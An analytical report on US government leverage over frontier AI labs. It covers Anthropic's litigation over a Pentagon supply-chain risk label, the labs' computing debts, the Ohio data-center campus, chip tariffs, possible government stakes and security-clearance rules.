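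Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court steps in, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

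### How a lost contract could cost billions

In March, Anthropic executives gave the California court sworn estimates of what the government's actions could cost.

| What Anthropic could lose | Executives' estimate |
|---|---|
| Defense Department contracts | more than $150 million a year |
| Expected public-sector revenue | more than $500 million |
| Sales to companies that depend on defense work | 50–100% of those sales |
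| Total revenue in 2026 | "multiple billions of dollars" |

These figures overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. The $150 million is also far larger than the $2 million the Pentagon committed when it signed Anthropic's 2025 agreement, so most of it probably came from other contracts, sales through partners such as Palantir, or orders Anthropic expected to receive.

Even so, $150 million was only about 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in February. If "multiple billions" meant just $2 billion, the total loss would be about 13 times the direct loss from Pentagon contracts and 14% of annualized revenue. Nearly all the difference would come from customers other than the Pentagon.

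The losses would spread first to Anthropic's sales to military contractors. Some had built Claude into products they sold to the Pentagon and would have to replace it there. A contractor might also drop Claude from its commercial work, because checking every use would be expensive and Hegseth had said that any business with Anthropic was forbidden.

Dropping Claude makes sense for the contractor even if its lawyers think Hegseth's ban is illegal and it doubts that he could enforce it. Suppose the contractor earns $800 million a year in profit from Pentagon work, and Claude is worth $10 million a year more to it than the next-best AI model. Losing all of the Pentagon work would cost it 80 times as much as giving up Claude, so it should switch if it thinks that keeping Claude raises the chance of losing that work by more than 1.25 percentage points.

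In Emerson's terms, the Pentagon was using its power over contractors against Anthropic, which barely depended on the Pentagon. A company like Lockheed Martin cannot risk offending the government, so the government can threaten Anthropic with the loss of Lockheed Martin's business. The government's share of Anthropic's revenue does not measure this kind of dependence. A contractor's payment for a Claude subscription in its accounts department counts as commercial revenue, but Hegseth's order put that kind of revenue at risk.

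Companies outside the defense industry were nervous too. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced that his department was dropping Claude. A bank with no government contracts might not want to explain to federal officials why it still relied on a company that the president had called a danger to national security. It could switch to another AI model even if it wasn't sure that anyone in the government would object to its using Claude.

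The executives gave their forecast under oath, and Lin noted that the government offered no evidence against it. But they were asking a judge for urgent help, so they had good reason to emphasize the worst case, and their forecast assumed that the whole policy would stay in force, including the ban on business with contractors. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court recognized that Anthropic might suffer significant losses, particularly if other agencies also removed Claude. But it described these as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the military's needs during a war.

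### Did the designation hurt Anthropic's business?

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $81 billion at the end of October, so the designation did not cripple the company. In court, the government cited this growth as evidence that the designation had not damaged Anthropic's reputation.

Lin gave this argument little weight because on March 26 she had blocked the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban and Trump's order, after the full policy had been in force for only about four weeks. Contractors then knew that a court had stopped the ban on doing business with Anthropic, and most civilian agencies could go back to using Claude. The sales figures from later months show how Anthropic did under a much weaker policy, with only the section 4713 designation still in effect.

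The AI market was also growing so quickly that an outsider would find it hard to see even a large loss in Anthropic's total revenue. Annualized revenue in October was $81 billion, 5.8 times the February figure. If the dispute drove away customers who would by now be spending $2 billion a year, revenue without the dispute would have been 5.9 times the February figure. If those customers would have been spending $10 billion a year, it would have been 6.5 times.

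To measure the loss, we would need to know how Anthropic would have done without the dispute, and no other company is similar enough to use as a comparison. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon and grew more slowly than Anthropic, but that doesn't show that refusing the Pentagon increases sales, because OpenAI relies more on consumer subscriptions and had different products to sell. The refusal may also have won Anthropic some customers who admired its stand, which would hide losses elsewhere. A better test would compare Anthropic's sales to defense contractors with its sales to similar companies that do no military work, before and after February 27. Anthropic has the data for this comparison, but the court's order does not include it.

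Still, the company's growth is good evidence for part of the revenue objection. Anthropic could give up all of its Pentagon revenue and still pay for its research and computing, unlike Lockheed Martin, which gets 72% of its sales from the US government. Anthropic also did not drop its two restrictions before the deadline, even though it was threatened with larger losses and could not have known that a judge would block most of the measures.

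The dispute also exposes a weakness in the objection, because commercial revenue helps a lab resist only if the government cannot easily threaten that revenue too. The most damaging threat, the ban on all business with military contractors, turned out to have no legal basis, but companies started looking for alternatives to Claude within weeks, before any court had ruled. An order can therefore do commercial harm even if the government later loses, and a lab with less cash or slower growth than Anthropic might give in rather than wait for a judge.

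### The other labs accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It defended the deal as safer than Anthropic's and said it included a "safety layer". In a memo to staff, Amodei called this "safety theater". Google and xAI also accepted the Pentagon's demand to use their models for any lawful purpose.

Judging by their public AI contracts, all of these labs got only a tiny part of their income from the government, so government revenue cannot explain why Anthropic refused and the others agreed. Some managers at the labs that agreed may have thought that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, as long as it obeys the law. They may also have wanted the work, or expected their own safeguards to prevent the worst uses. xAI also had the launch contracts of its new owner, SpaceX, to protect. Without records of how each company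 made its decision, we cannot say how much any of them feared being treated as Anthropic was.

The Pentagon had much less to lose by punishing Anthropic because rival labs were willing to take its place. Hegseth had used those rivals as an argument in the February 24 meeting. If all four labs had refused, he would have had to accept some limits, do without the best American models, or try to force several companies at once. With the other three ready to agree, he could exclude Anthropic and still have AI for the military, although replacing Claude was harder than he suggested.

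Competition also made the threat to Anthropic's commercial sales more serious. A nervous contractor could switch to OpenAI or Google and get a broadly similar product. During the Cold War, AT&T's customers usually had no other telephone company to switch to, so the Pentagon could not have scared them off in the same way.

An agreement to refuse the Pentagon's terms together would have protected the labs, but the first to break it would have gained the military's business and perhaps some of its rivals' worried customers. Such an agreement might also violate antitrust law. Some OpenAI and Google employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but they did so as individuals, and their employers kept their agreements with the Pentagon.

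The judges' comments suggest that the Pentagon would have had similar grounds for excluding any other lab. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and their makers also train restrictions into them. Anthropic differed from the other labs in refusing to sign the Pentagon's terms. Under the majority's ruling, a lab that accepts those terms today could face the same designation if it later objects to a new term.

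The government still needed Anthropic, even though rival companies were willing to work with it. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. On April 17, while the government was still fighting Anthropic in both courts, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Around the same time, news reports cited in Lin's order said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos.

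## Could chips, power and capital for data centers make the labs dependent?

The labs depend heavily on the companies that supply and finance their computing power, but so far only slightly on the government. The clearest exception is a planned data center campus in Ohio, where OpenAI expects to use electricity that the US government controls. A slump in AI sales could make the labs much more dependent on the government, because they have promised to pay for computing many years ahead and might need a rescue.

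### Who supplies the computing power?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). It runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Landlords, cloud companies and firms that lease out chips pay for the buildings and hardware, and rely on Anthropic's payments to repay their own loans.

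Some suppliers are also investors. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and offers it a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Google DeepMind and xAI need outside suppliers less because their parent companies own large data centers. SpaceX, xAI's parent, has enough capacity to rent some to Anthropic.

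By November 2026 Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totaled $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest is due from 2031 to 2045.

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730.4 billion, counting each at its maximum value. OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The two numbers measure different things, since contracts can run past 2030 and a forecast can include capacity that OpenAI has yet to order. AIStockWire's total for Anthropic on the same basis is $671.5 billion, which is lower than $900.9 billion mainly because it leaves out data center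 leases.

OpenAI's total includes about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Amazon's contracts with the two labs are worth $248 billion combined. No government agency is a supplier on a similar scale.

### What happens if sales slow?

Many of these contracts require a lab to pay for a minimum amount of computing even if the lab doesn't use it. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including large deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic can end those three deals if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem, but not if it loses its own customers. It can partly cancel contracts worth another $218 billion. Public documents don't disclose the cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts.

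Suppose a lab has sales of $100 billion a year. It spends $70 billion on computing and $20 billion on everything else, which leaves a profit of $10 billion. If sales fall by 30% and the lab can cut its computing spending by the same proportion, its computing bill drops to $49 billion and it still makes a profit of $1 billion. If it has to pay the full $70 billion for computing, it loses $20 billion.

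Anthropic has little room for a fall in sales. At its October run rate of $81 billion, the payments due over 12 months would take 87% of revenue. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, its commitments average about $117 billion a year, well above that run rate. Its sales therefore need to keep growing, though they can grow more slowly than they did in 2026.

Anthropic has some protection. Its stock market listing raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. That would cover more than a year of its payments for computing. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company planned around a cautious growth scenario, with only about a 10% chance that actual growth would be lower. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) also reports that Amodei described the opposite risk, that a lab with too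 little computing will lose customers to its competitors.

A lab in trouble could try to resell its spare capacity, but in a slump other labs would be selling too. It could also ask its suppliers for easier terms. Oracle would have good reason to agree, since all of its roughly $300 billion in AI computing contracts trace to OpenAI, according to AIStockWire. In November Oracle said that it had fully funded the work after raising $20 billion, and that any reports to the contrary were wrong (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). A supplier that has borrowed to build for one customer can lose more if that customer goes bankrupt than if it gives the customer a discount.

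### Land and permits

Most American data centers are on private land, and local governments decide whether a company may build there. Developers may also need federal permits to fill wetlands. To run gas turbines, they may need permits under federal air pollution law, which state or local officials usually issue. In Memphis, for example, the county health department decided whether xAI could run gas turbines at its data center. A project needs a federal environmental review only when a federal agency is involved, for instance by granting a permit or providing land.

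Washington has mainly used these powers to help the labs. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up approvals for large data centers and to offer federal land for them. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The administration has also been rushing the environmental review of the power plant that would serve OpenAI's Ohio campus, according to Raw Story's *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026), which cites Heatmap News.

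Land is easy to replace before construction starts. A lab that cannot get a federal site can look for a private one, though it may face local opposition. AIStockWire reports that eight Ohio towns voted to ban data centers above 25 megawatts. Once a developer has spent billions on a site, failing to get a permit costs much more. But the lab may not bear the whole cost, because some of Anthropic's leases depend on the landlord getting its permits.

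A permitting bill before Congress, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would help the industry further. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) say in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that the bill is full of giveaways to AI companies and part of a White House effort to protect them from economic reality. Even if they are right, the bill would give officials little control over any one lab, because a law that entitles every developer to a quick decision leaves an official less room to delay a particular company's permit. A president who chooses which projects to speed up has more power over the companies behind them.

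### Electricity and the Ohio campus

Electricity is harder to replace than land, because new power plants and transmission lines take years to build. Utilities and state regulators mostly decide who can connect to the grid and at what price. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees long-distance transmission, and in October 2025 the energy secretary asked it for rules that would connect large users faster. The secretary can also direct the generation and delivery of electricity for short periods in an emergency. The government has not publicly used either authority to pressure a lab.

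Labs can avoid part of the grid problem by using power plants beside their data centers. Anthropic plans to power some sites with dedicated gas plants, and some of its power and data center agreements run for 20 years. It will still need gas, turbines and air permits.

The Ohio project gives federal officials a more direct role. In February 2026 Trump announced a $33 billion, 9.2-gigawatt gas plant in Pike County, the largest in American history, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *OpenAI in Talks to Lease OH Data Center* (2026). SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, would run it. Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch (2026) report in *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* that Japan is paying for the power under a trade deal, but the US government controls it, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick helps decide who gets it. Anthropic, Microsoft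 and Google also talked to Lutnick about the site.

OpenAI won, and in August it announced that it would lease most of the campus (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). The lease is for 20 years, according to Law360's *2 Firms Guide Ohio Uranium Site Data Center Development*.

Because several labs wanted the site and a cabinet member could favor one over another, they had a reason to stay on good terms with the administration, however much they earned from private customers. By early July, while OpenAI was negotiating for the site, it had reportedly offered the government shares in the company. A company seeking such a large favor has an obvious reason to be generous, though the timing doesn't prove that the offer was connected to the negotiations.

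OpenAI now has the site, and the government's remaining influence over the company depends on terms that are not public. If officials can redirect the electricity later, they could threaten to do so for two decades. If the lease guarantees the supply, they lost most of their influence when they chose OpenAI as the tenant.

The campus is also still a plan. OpenAI wants 30 gigawatts of computing by 2030, and the whole Ohio project would provide 10. But Shillcock (2026) reports in *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* that construction will take six years, so much of that capacity would arrive after 2030. Gearino (2026) found in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* that analysts saw more potential pitfalls than promise in the power plant. OpenAI could run its present business without the site, but would struggle to replace it in its plans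 for the 2030s.

The administration also needs a tenant for the project. *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* (Steffen, 2026) reports that an assistant energy secretary visited Cincinnati in October to promote it. If OpenAI pulled out, the president's record-breaking power plant would lose its main customer, though rivals have already shown interest in replacing OpenAI.

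### Tariffs and priority orders for chips

The labs' suppliers import most of their advanced chips, especially from Taiwan. A 1962 trade law lets the president put tariffs on imports that threaten national security. In January 2026 Trump used it to put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips, but exempted chips for American data centers.

Ending that exemption could be expensive. Parekh puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at more than $50 billion. If $30 billion of that were spent on imported chips, a 25% tariff would add $7.5 billion. The labs could not quickly avoid the tariff, because American factories make only a small part of the advanced chips they need. But a general tariff would also hit rival labs, so it is a poor way to punish one lab. Officials would have much more control if they could exempt particular companies.

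The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth raised in his dispute with Anthropic, also lets the government require suppliers to fill defense orders before commercial ones, though the limits of this power are disputed for AI. The government has not publicly used the act to take chips away from a lab.

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by a former technical employee of a frontier lab, describes how officials could use chips and power to favor obedient labs. They could lean on chip makers to change delivery schedules, or on grid operators to change who gets electricity first. New chip orders take months or years to have an effect. Handing an existing data center to another lab could take only weeks, if the new user was able to run it.

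Anthropic could handle a delay at one chip maker better than many companies, because it already uses four kinds of chip. But it has little spare capacity. It told investors that customers usually want more computing than it has, and it orders capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. OpenAI has promised to use only Nvidia equipment in Ohio, so it has given up the flexibility to switch chip makers there.

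### The national laboratories' computers

The Energy Department owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers and can decide who uses them. A university researcher may have no other way to run a very large simulation, but these machines are much too small to matter to the leading labs. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, uses about 30 megawatts, a thousandth of the power OpenAI wants by 2030.

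The AI labs work with the national laboratories for reasons other than computing power, such as scientific data, expertise in nuclear security and a chance to show what their models can do. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to provide a model for government scientists to use on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and it was not relying on the government for its own computing.

### Pressure through the cloud companies

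Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle supply the labs and also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Officials could threaten those sales to make a cloud company cut off a lab. Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic came close to this. Taken literally, it would have stopped Amazon and Google from renting Anthropic the computers that run Claude, which would have been far more dangerous to Anthropic than losing the Pentagon as a customer.

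The cloud companies kept doing business with Anthropic. Its fixed and minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026, and it later added or amended agreements worth about $245 billion. This is good evidence that the dispute did not drive away its main suppliers, but weaker evidence of what they would do under a lawful ban, because a court soon blocked Hegseth's order.

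Their finances help explain why they stayed. Even all $9 billion of the Pentagon's main cloud program would equal less than 4% of Amazon's $248 billion in contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, so losing a lab would cost Amazon far more than losing the program. The Pentagon would also have trouble replacing a cloud company that already runs many of its systems.

Officials can also pressure these suppliers through antitrust cases, tariffs and, for Nvidia, the licenses it needs to sell advanced chips to China. A supplier might quietly delay a lab's order to protect something it values more. Such pressure would be hard to prove, because deliveries of scarce chips often run late anyway.

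SpaceX is probably the supplier that the government could influence most easily. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Parekh. SpaceX relies on government launch contracts and also owns a rival lab. If officials asked SpaceX to drop Anthropic, it could do so without breaking the contract, and Anthropic would have three months to replace $15 billion a year of computing while spare capacity is scarce.

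### Would the government guarantee the labs' debts?

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the federal government might "backstop" the borrowing behind AI data centers. Under a backstop, taxpayers would cover part of the lenders' losses if the borrower failed. After an outcry Friar withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that if one lab failed, others would take its place.

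Even so, OpenAI had asked the White House in October 2025 to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. The government has also lent money to companies that supply data centers with power. In November 2025 the Energy Department announced a $1 billion loan to help Constellation restart a Pennsylvania nuclear reactor whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. Loans like this help the AI industry, but they give officials little direct control over a lab because the power company owes the money.

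OpenAI got its guarantee for the Ohio campus from Nvidia. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so the developer could borrow more cheaply if a richer company promised to cover the payments. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Nvidia first discussed guaranteeing about $250 billion and then cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion. The final figure was $105 billion. In return, OpenAI agreed to use only Nvidia's equipment on the campus, according to *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026).

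A government guarantee could come with political conditions in the same way. How much a lab would concede depends on how much the guarantee saves. If a lab or its data center developer could borrow $100 billion at 8% interest on its own and at 5% with federal backing, the guarantee would save $3 billion a year. A healthy lab should refuse conditions that would cost it more than that. If nobody will lend without the guarantee, the lab may have to choose between the government's terms and bankruptcy.

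A lab would probably reach that point only if its sales fell well short of its computing bills, investors refused it new money or demanded most of the company in exchange, and its suppliers refused easier terms. This combination is most likely in an industry-wide slump, when suppliers and lenders are also short of money.

The government would also have to want to help. If one lab failed while the others thrived, Sacks's argument would be persuasive, because rivals could take over its customers, staff and data centers. But if several labs stopped paying at once, the losses would spread to Oracle and other suppliers, to their lenders and to the stock market. A government that had ruled out bailouts might then change its mind, as governments have in past financial crises.

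jhallard calls this the "bailout trap". In the essay's scenario, a political fight scares investors away from a lab that has huge computing bills. The government then guarantees its loans and computing contracts, and demands board seats, regular reports and more classified work. The best researchers leave, and the government ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind.

The demands in this scenario are realistic. During the 2009 rescue of General Motors, the Obama administration pushed out the company's chief executive before giving it more money. An AI lab might also have to lift restrictions on military use, give agencies priority when computing power is scarce or let officials review its models before release. The collapse that follows is more speculative. Many researchers might accept such terms if the lab would otherwise close, and rival labs might not have the money to hire them.

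### Government shares in the labs

The government can also seek influence by becoming a part owner. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, using $8.9 billion in support it had already awarded the company. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Intel had little choice, because it needed the money and could not be sure of getting it otherwise.

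Officials have no comparable grants to withhold from the labs, but both sides have discussed government stakes. In June 2026 Trump said a partnership between the public and the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. In July there was news that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. That stake would be worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by then, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Stakes in both companies were still only a possibility in October, when Trump told TIME "I might", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake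 in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Giving the government shares would not make OpenAI depend on government money, because the government would pay nothing for them and would have no funding to withdraw. A 5% vote would not be enough to control the company either. Kyrylenko (2026) objects in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that stakes in AI companies would concentrate more power in Washington. How much power the government gained would depend largely on the rights that come with the shares. The special stake in U.S. Steel let the administration stop a plant closure, while an ordinary minority holding might give officials little more than dividends. Ownership could also protect OpenAI a little, because officials who damaged the company would lower the value of the government's own shares.

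### Plants that the government owned

During the Cold War the government owned many of the factories and machines that weapons makers used. General Dynamics built F-16 fighters at Air Force Plant 4 in Fort Worth, and Lockheed built transport planes at Air Force Plant 6 in Georgia. A contractor generally needed permission to use government machines for other customers. Aerospace companies could take on very large projects while owning little equipment because the government provided plants and made progress payments.

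Anthropic also owns little of the equipment it uses, but private companies own the rest. A landlord or cloud company that takes back a data center will usually want to rent it to another customer. It has no interest in how Anthropic's models behave in war. Private owners can still make demands, as Nvidia did in Ohio, but they mostly want money or more business.

The Ohio campus is on the site of a Cold War plant that the government built in the 1950s to enrich uranium. A subsidiary of the tire maker Goodyear ran the plant for three decades. The government was the subsidiary's only customer there, owned the plant and decided what it made. OpenAI will rent from a private developer and can use the computers to serve customers worldwide. But if the government can cut off the electricity, it can threaten those commercial sales without buying anything from OpenAI.

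## Could security clearances and classified work make the labs dependent?

Clearances give the government little power over the labs today, because a lab that lost access to classified work would keep almost all of its business. Clearances would give the government much more power if a lab needed them to do research for its ordinary customers. In December 2026, news reports said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, was considering requiring clearances for AI research on encryption.

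### How a company gets into classified work

A company needs a government approval called a facility clearance to do classified work, and it cannot apply for one itself. Under the federal regulation *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), an agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and the work must require access to classified information.

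The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, handles most companies' applications for security clearance. It checks that the company is American, operates in the United States and has a record of lawful conduct. The company's top manager and its two main security officials need personal clearances. DCSA officials also have a good deal of discretion, because they can turn a company down if they judge the risk to national security unacceptable.

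Foreign ownership can delay a clearance. A company that DCSA finds to be under foreign ownership, control or influence stays ineligible until it and DCSA agree on a remedy, according to eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*. If the foreign investor's stake is too small to elect a director, a board resolution that excludes the investor from classified matters may be enough. If the investor is entitled to a board seat, the company needs a formal security agreement and at least one cleared outside director. If the investor effectively controls the company, it may have to transfer its votes to American citizens whom DCSA approves.

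These rules matter to the labs because they have raised so much money abroad. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and Anthropic has taken money from the sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar. A small stake with no board seat should need only the mildest remedy. But the rules also cover foreign influence that doesn't come from ownership, and the listed remedies include diversifying or reducing foreign income. Foreign sales, which make a lab less dependent on the Pentagon as a customer, could therefore count against it when it seeks a clearance. Cooley GO, a law firm's guide for startups, suggests that a company planning to seek a clearance might limit foreign investors from its founding.

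Employees who handle classified information need personal clearances as well. Non-citizens can get limited access, up to the secret level, only in rare cases when the government urgently needs a skill that no available citizen has, according to eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018). DCSA also has to authorize the company's computer systems before they process classified information.

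| Step | Who decides | How the government can withdraw it | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | an agency or a cleared contractor | the sponsor ends the project | none in the clearance rules |
| Facility clearance | usually DCSA | bar new classified contracts, end the clearance when the need ends, or revoke it for poor security | none in the sections on facility clearances |
| Foreign ownership remedy | usually DCSA | end eligibility if the company won't negotiate in good faith | government appeal channels |
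| Personal clearance | usually the Pentagon | suspend or revoke it | a hearing for contractors' employees |
| Computer system | usually DCSA | withdraw the authorization | none in the section on systems |

The hearings for employees date from a Cold War dispute. In 1953 the Navy revoked William Greene's access to secrets, and the contractor where he was general manager dismissed him. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that nobody had authorized the government to revoke his access without letting him confront his accusers, and President Eisenhower created a hearing process the next year. But in a 1988 case the court stressed that agencies have wide discretion over clearances, and since then judges have rarely examined whether a particular refusal was right.

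Ending a company's clearance sponsorship is therefore a quieter way to pressure it than the supply chain risk designation that Anthropic fought in two courts. The agency doesn't have to publicly call the company a danger, and the company would have much less to challenge.

Labs can avoid some of these steps by working through companies that have already completed them. Claude reached the military's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and cloud services, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). In such systems, the classified documents stay in a separate library. The software looks up the relevant passages, gives them to the model along with the user's question, and can delete both afterwards. The lab's researchers don't need to see the documents, and the model doesn't need to train on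 them.

The rules also let DCSA deny a parent company access to classified information if a subsidiary does all the classified work. A lab could then keep most of its staff and research outside the clearance system, much as General Electric could keep its military business separate from its other businesses.

### What the labs agreed to do

In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet had sued to obtain. The documents cover the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and some later amendments.

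Besides providing access to their models, all four labs agreed to brief the Pentagon on how well the models performed and where the technology was heading, and to comment on its plans for adopting AI. They also agreed to join officials in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis through discussion. Google would also tell the Pentagon how America's adversaries use AI.

The contracts also called for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the labs would predict what might go wrong with their next models. The stated aim was to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". In the Cairo Review's account of soft nationalization, the government starts by gaining visibility into the labs' work. These contracts gave the government some visibility for very little money, although a lab could end that by giving up its contract.

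Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts have so far offered little evidence and tend to stress risks that serve the labs' interests. She sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report on the risks of their own products. If she is right, the arrangement also gives the labs influence over the Pentagon, which would rely on them to learn which of their future products to worry about.

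In return, the Pentagon could give the labs test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for using AI. This would help a lab learn what the military wants, build a better product for it, and try to change the plans by commenting on them. Outsiders have difficulty getting this information or a chance to comment.

OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, went further by committing the company to place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or field of warfare. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this proves little because The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks.

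Two other documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize how often its models refuse military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such term. OpenAI also said its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two resemble the restrictions that Anthropic lost its place for defending. Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's terms restrict the Pentagon as much.

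### What would a lab lose?

A lab shut out of classified work would lose its briefings, its say in the military's plans, and a market in which the US government is the only buyer. But a bank or software company that buys Claude doesn't need its supplier to hold a clearance, so commercial sales could continue.

Anthropic's rising valuation suggests that investors did not think the company needed classified work to succeed. In early March, Fortune (2026) reported that investors had recently valued the company at $380 billion. It warned that the Pentagon's designation could be devastating for those investors. By mid-June, Fortune put the valuation at nearly $1 trillion.

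Government help against foreign spies would be harder for a lab to replace than military sales. In December 2026, the NSA said that foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI companies' technology and people, and that it was working with the companies to defend them (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). A lab can hire security experts, but they don't have the intelligence the NSA collects. The lab's commercial business would also suffer if a rival stole a model that had cost billions of dollars to develop.

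The government has its own reason to protect even a lab it dislikes, because a foreign power could use a stolen model against the United States. The NSA was still dealing with Anthropic over encryption research after the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's exclusion from Pentagon systems. A company also may not need a classified contract to get warnings about cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security has a program that shares classified information about them with companies that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants, and have no other classified work. A lab would have to qualify as critical infrastructure to join.

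### How far did the military depend on Claude?

Anthropic calls itself the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. By early 2026 the Pentagon relied on it heavily. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with the company, later said that whatever one thought of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model". German more cautiously describes Claude as "among the only" language models approved for classified networks.

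Replacing Claude took longer than the six months President Trump had allowed, which ended in late August. On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, Palantir's military intelligence and targeting system, had moved months earlier. In March, after the ban was announced, US Central Command was still using Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept.

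The Pentagon meanwhile found new suppliers. On May 1 it announced agreements with seven companies to run AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia. It added Oracle later that day, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The approvals cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems.

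The companies agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology, according to The Washington Times (2026). This resembles the "all lawful uses" terms that Anthropic had rejected. The Pentagon did not say what it was paying, if anything, or when the models would be available. Some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still settling the details.

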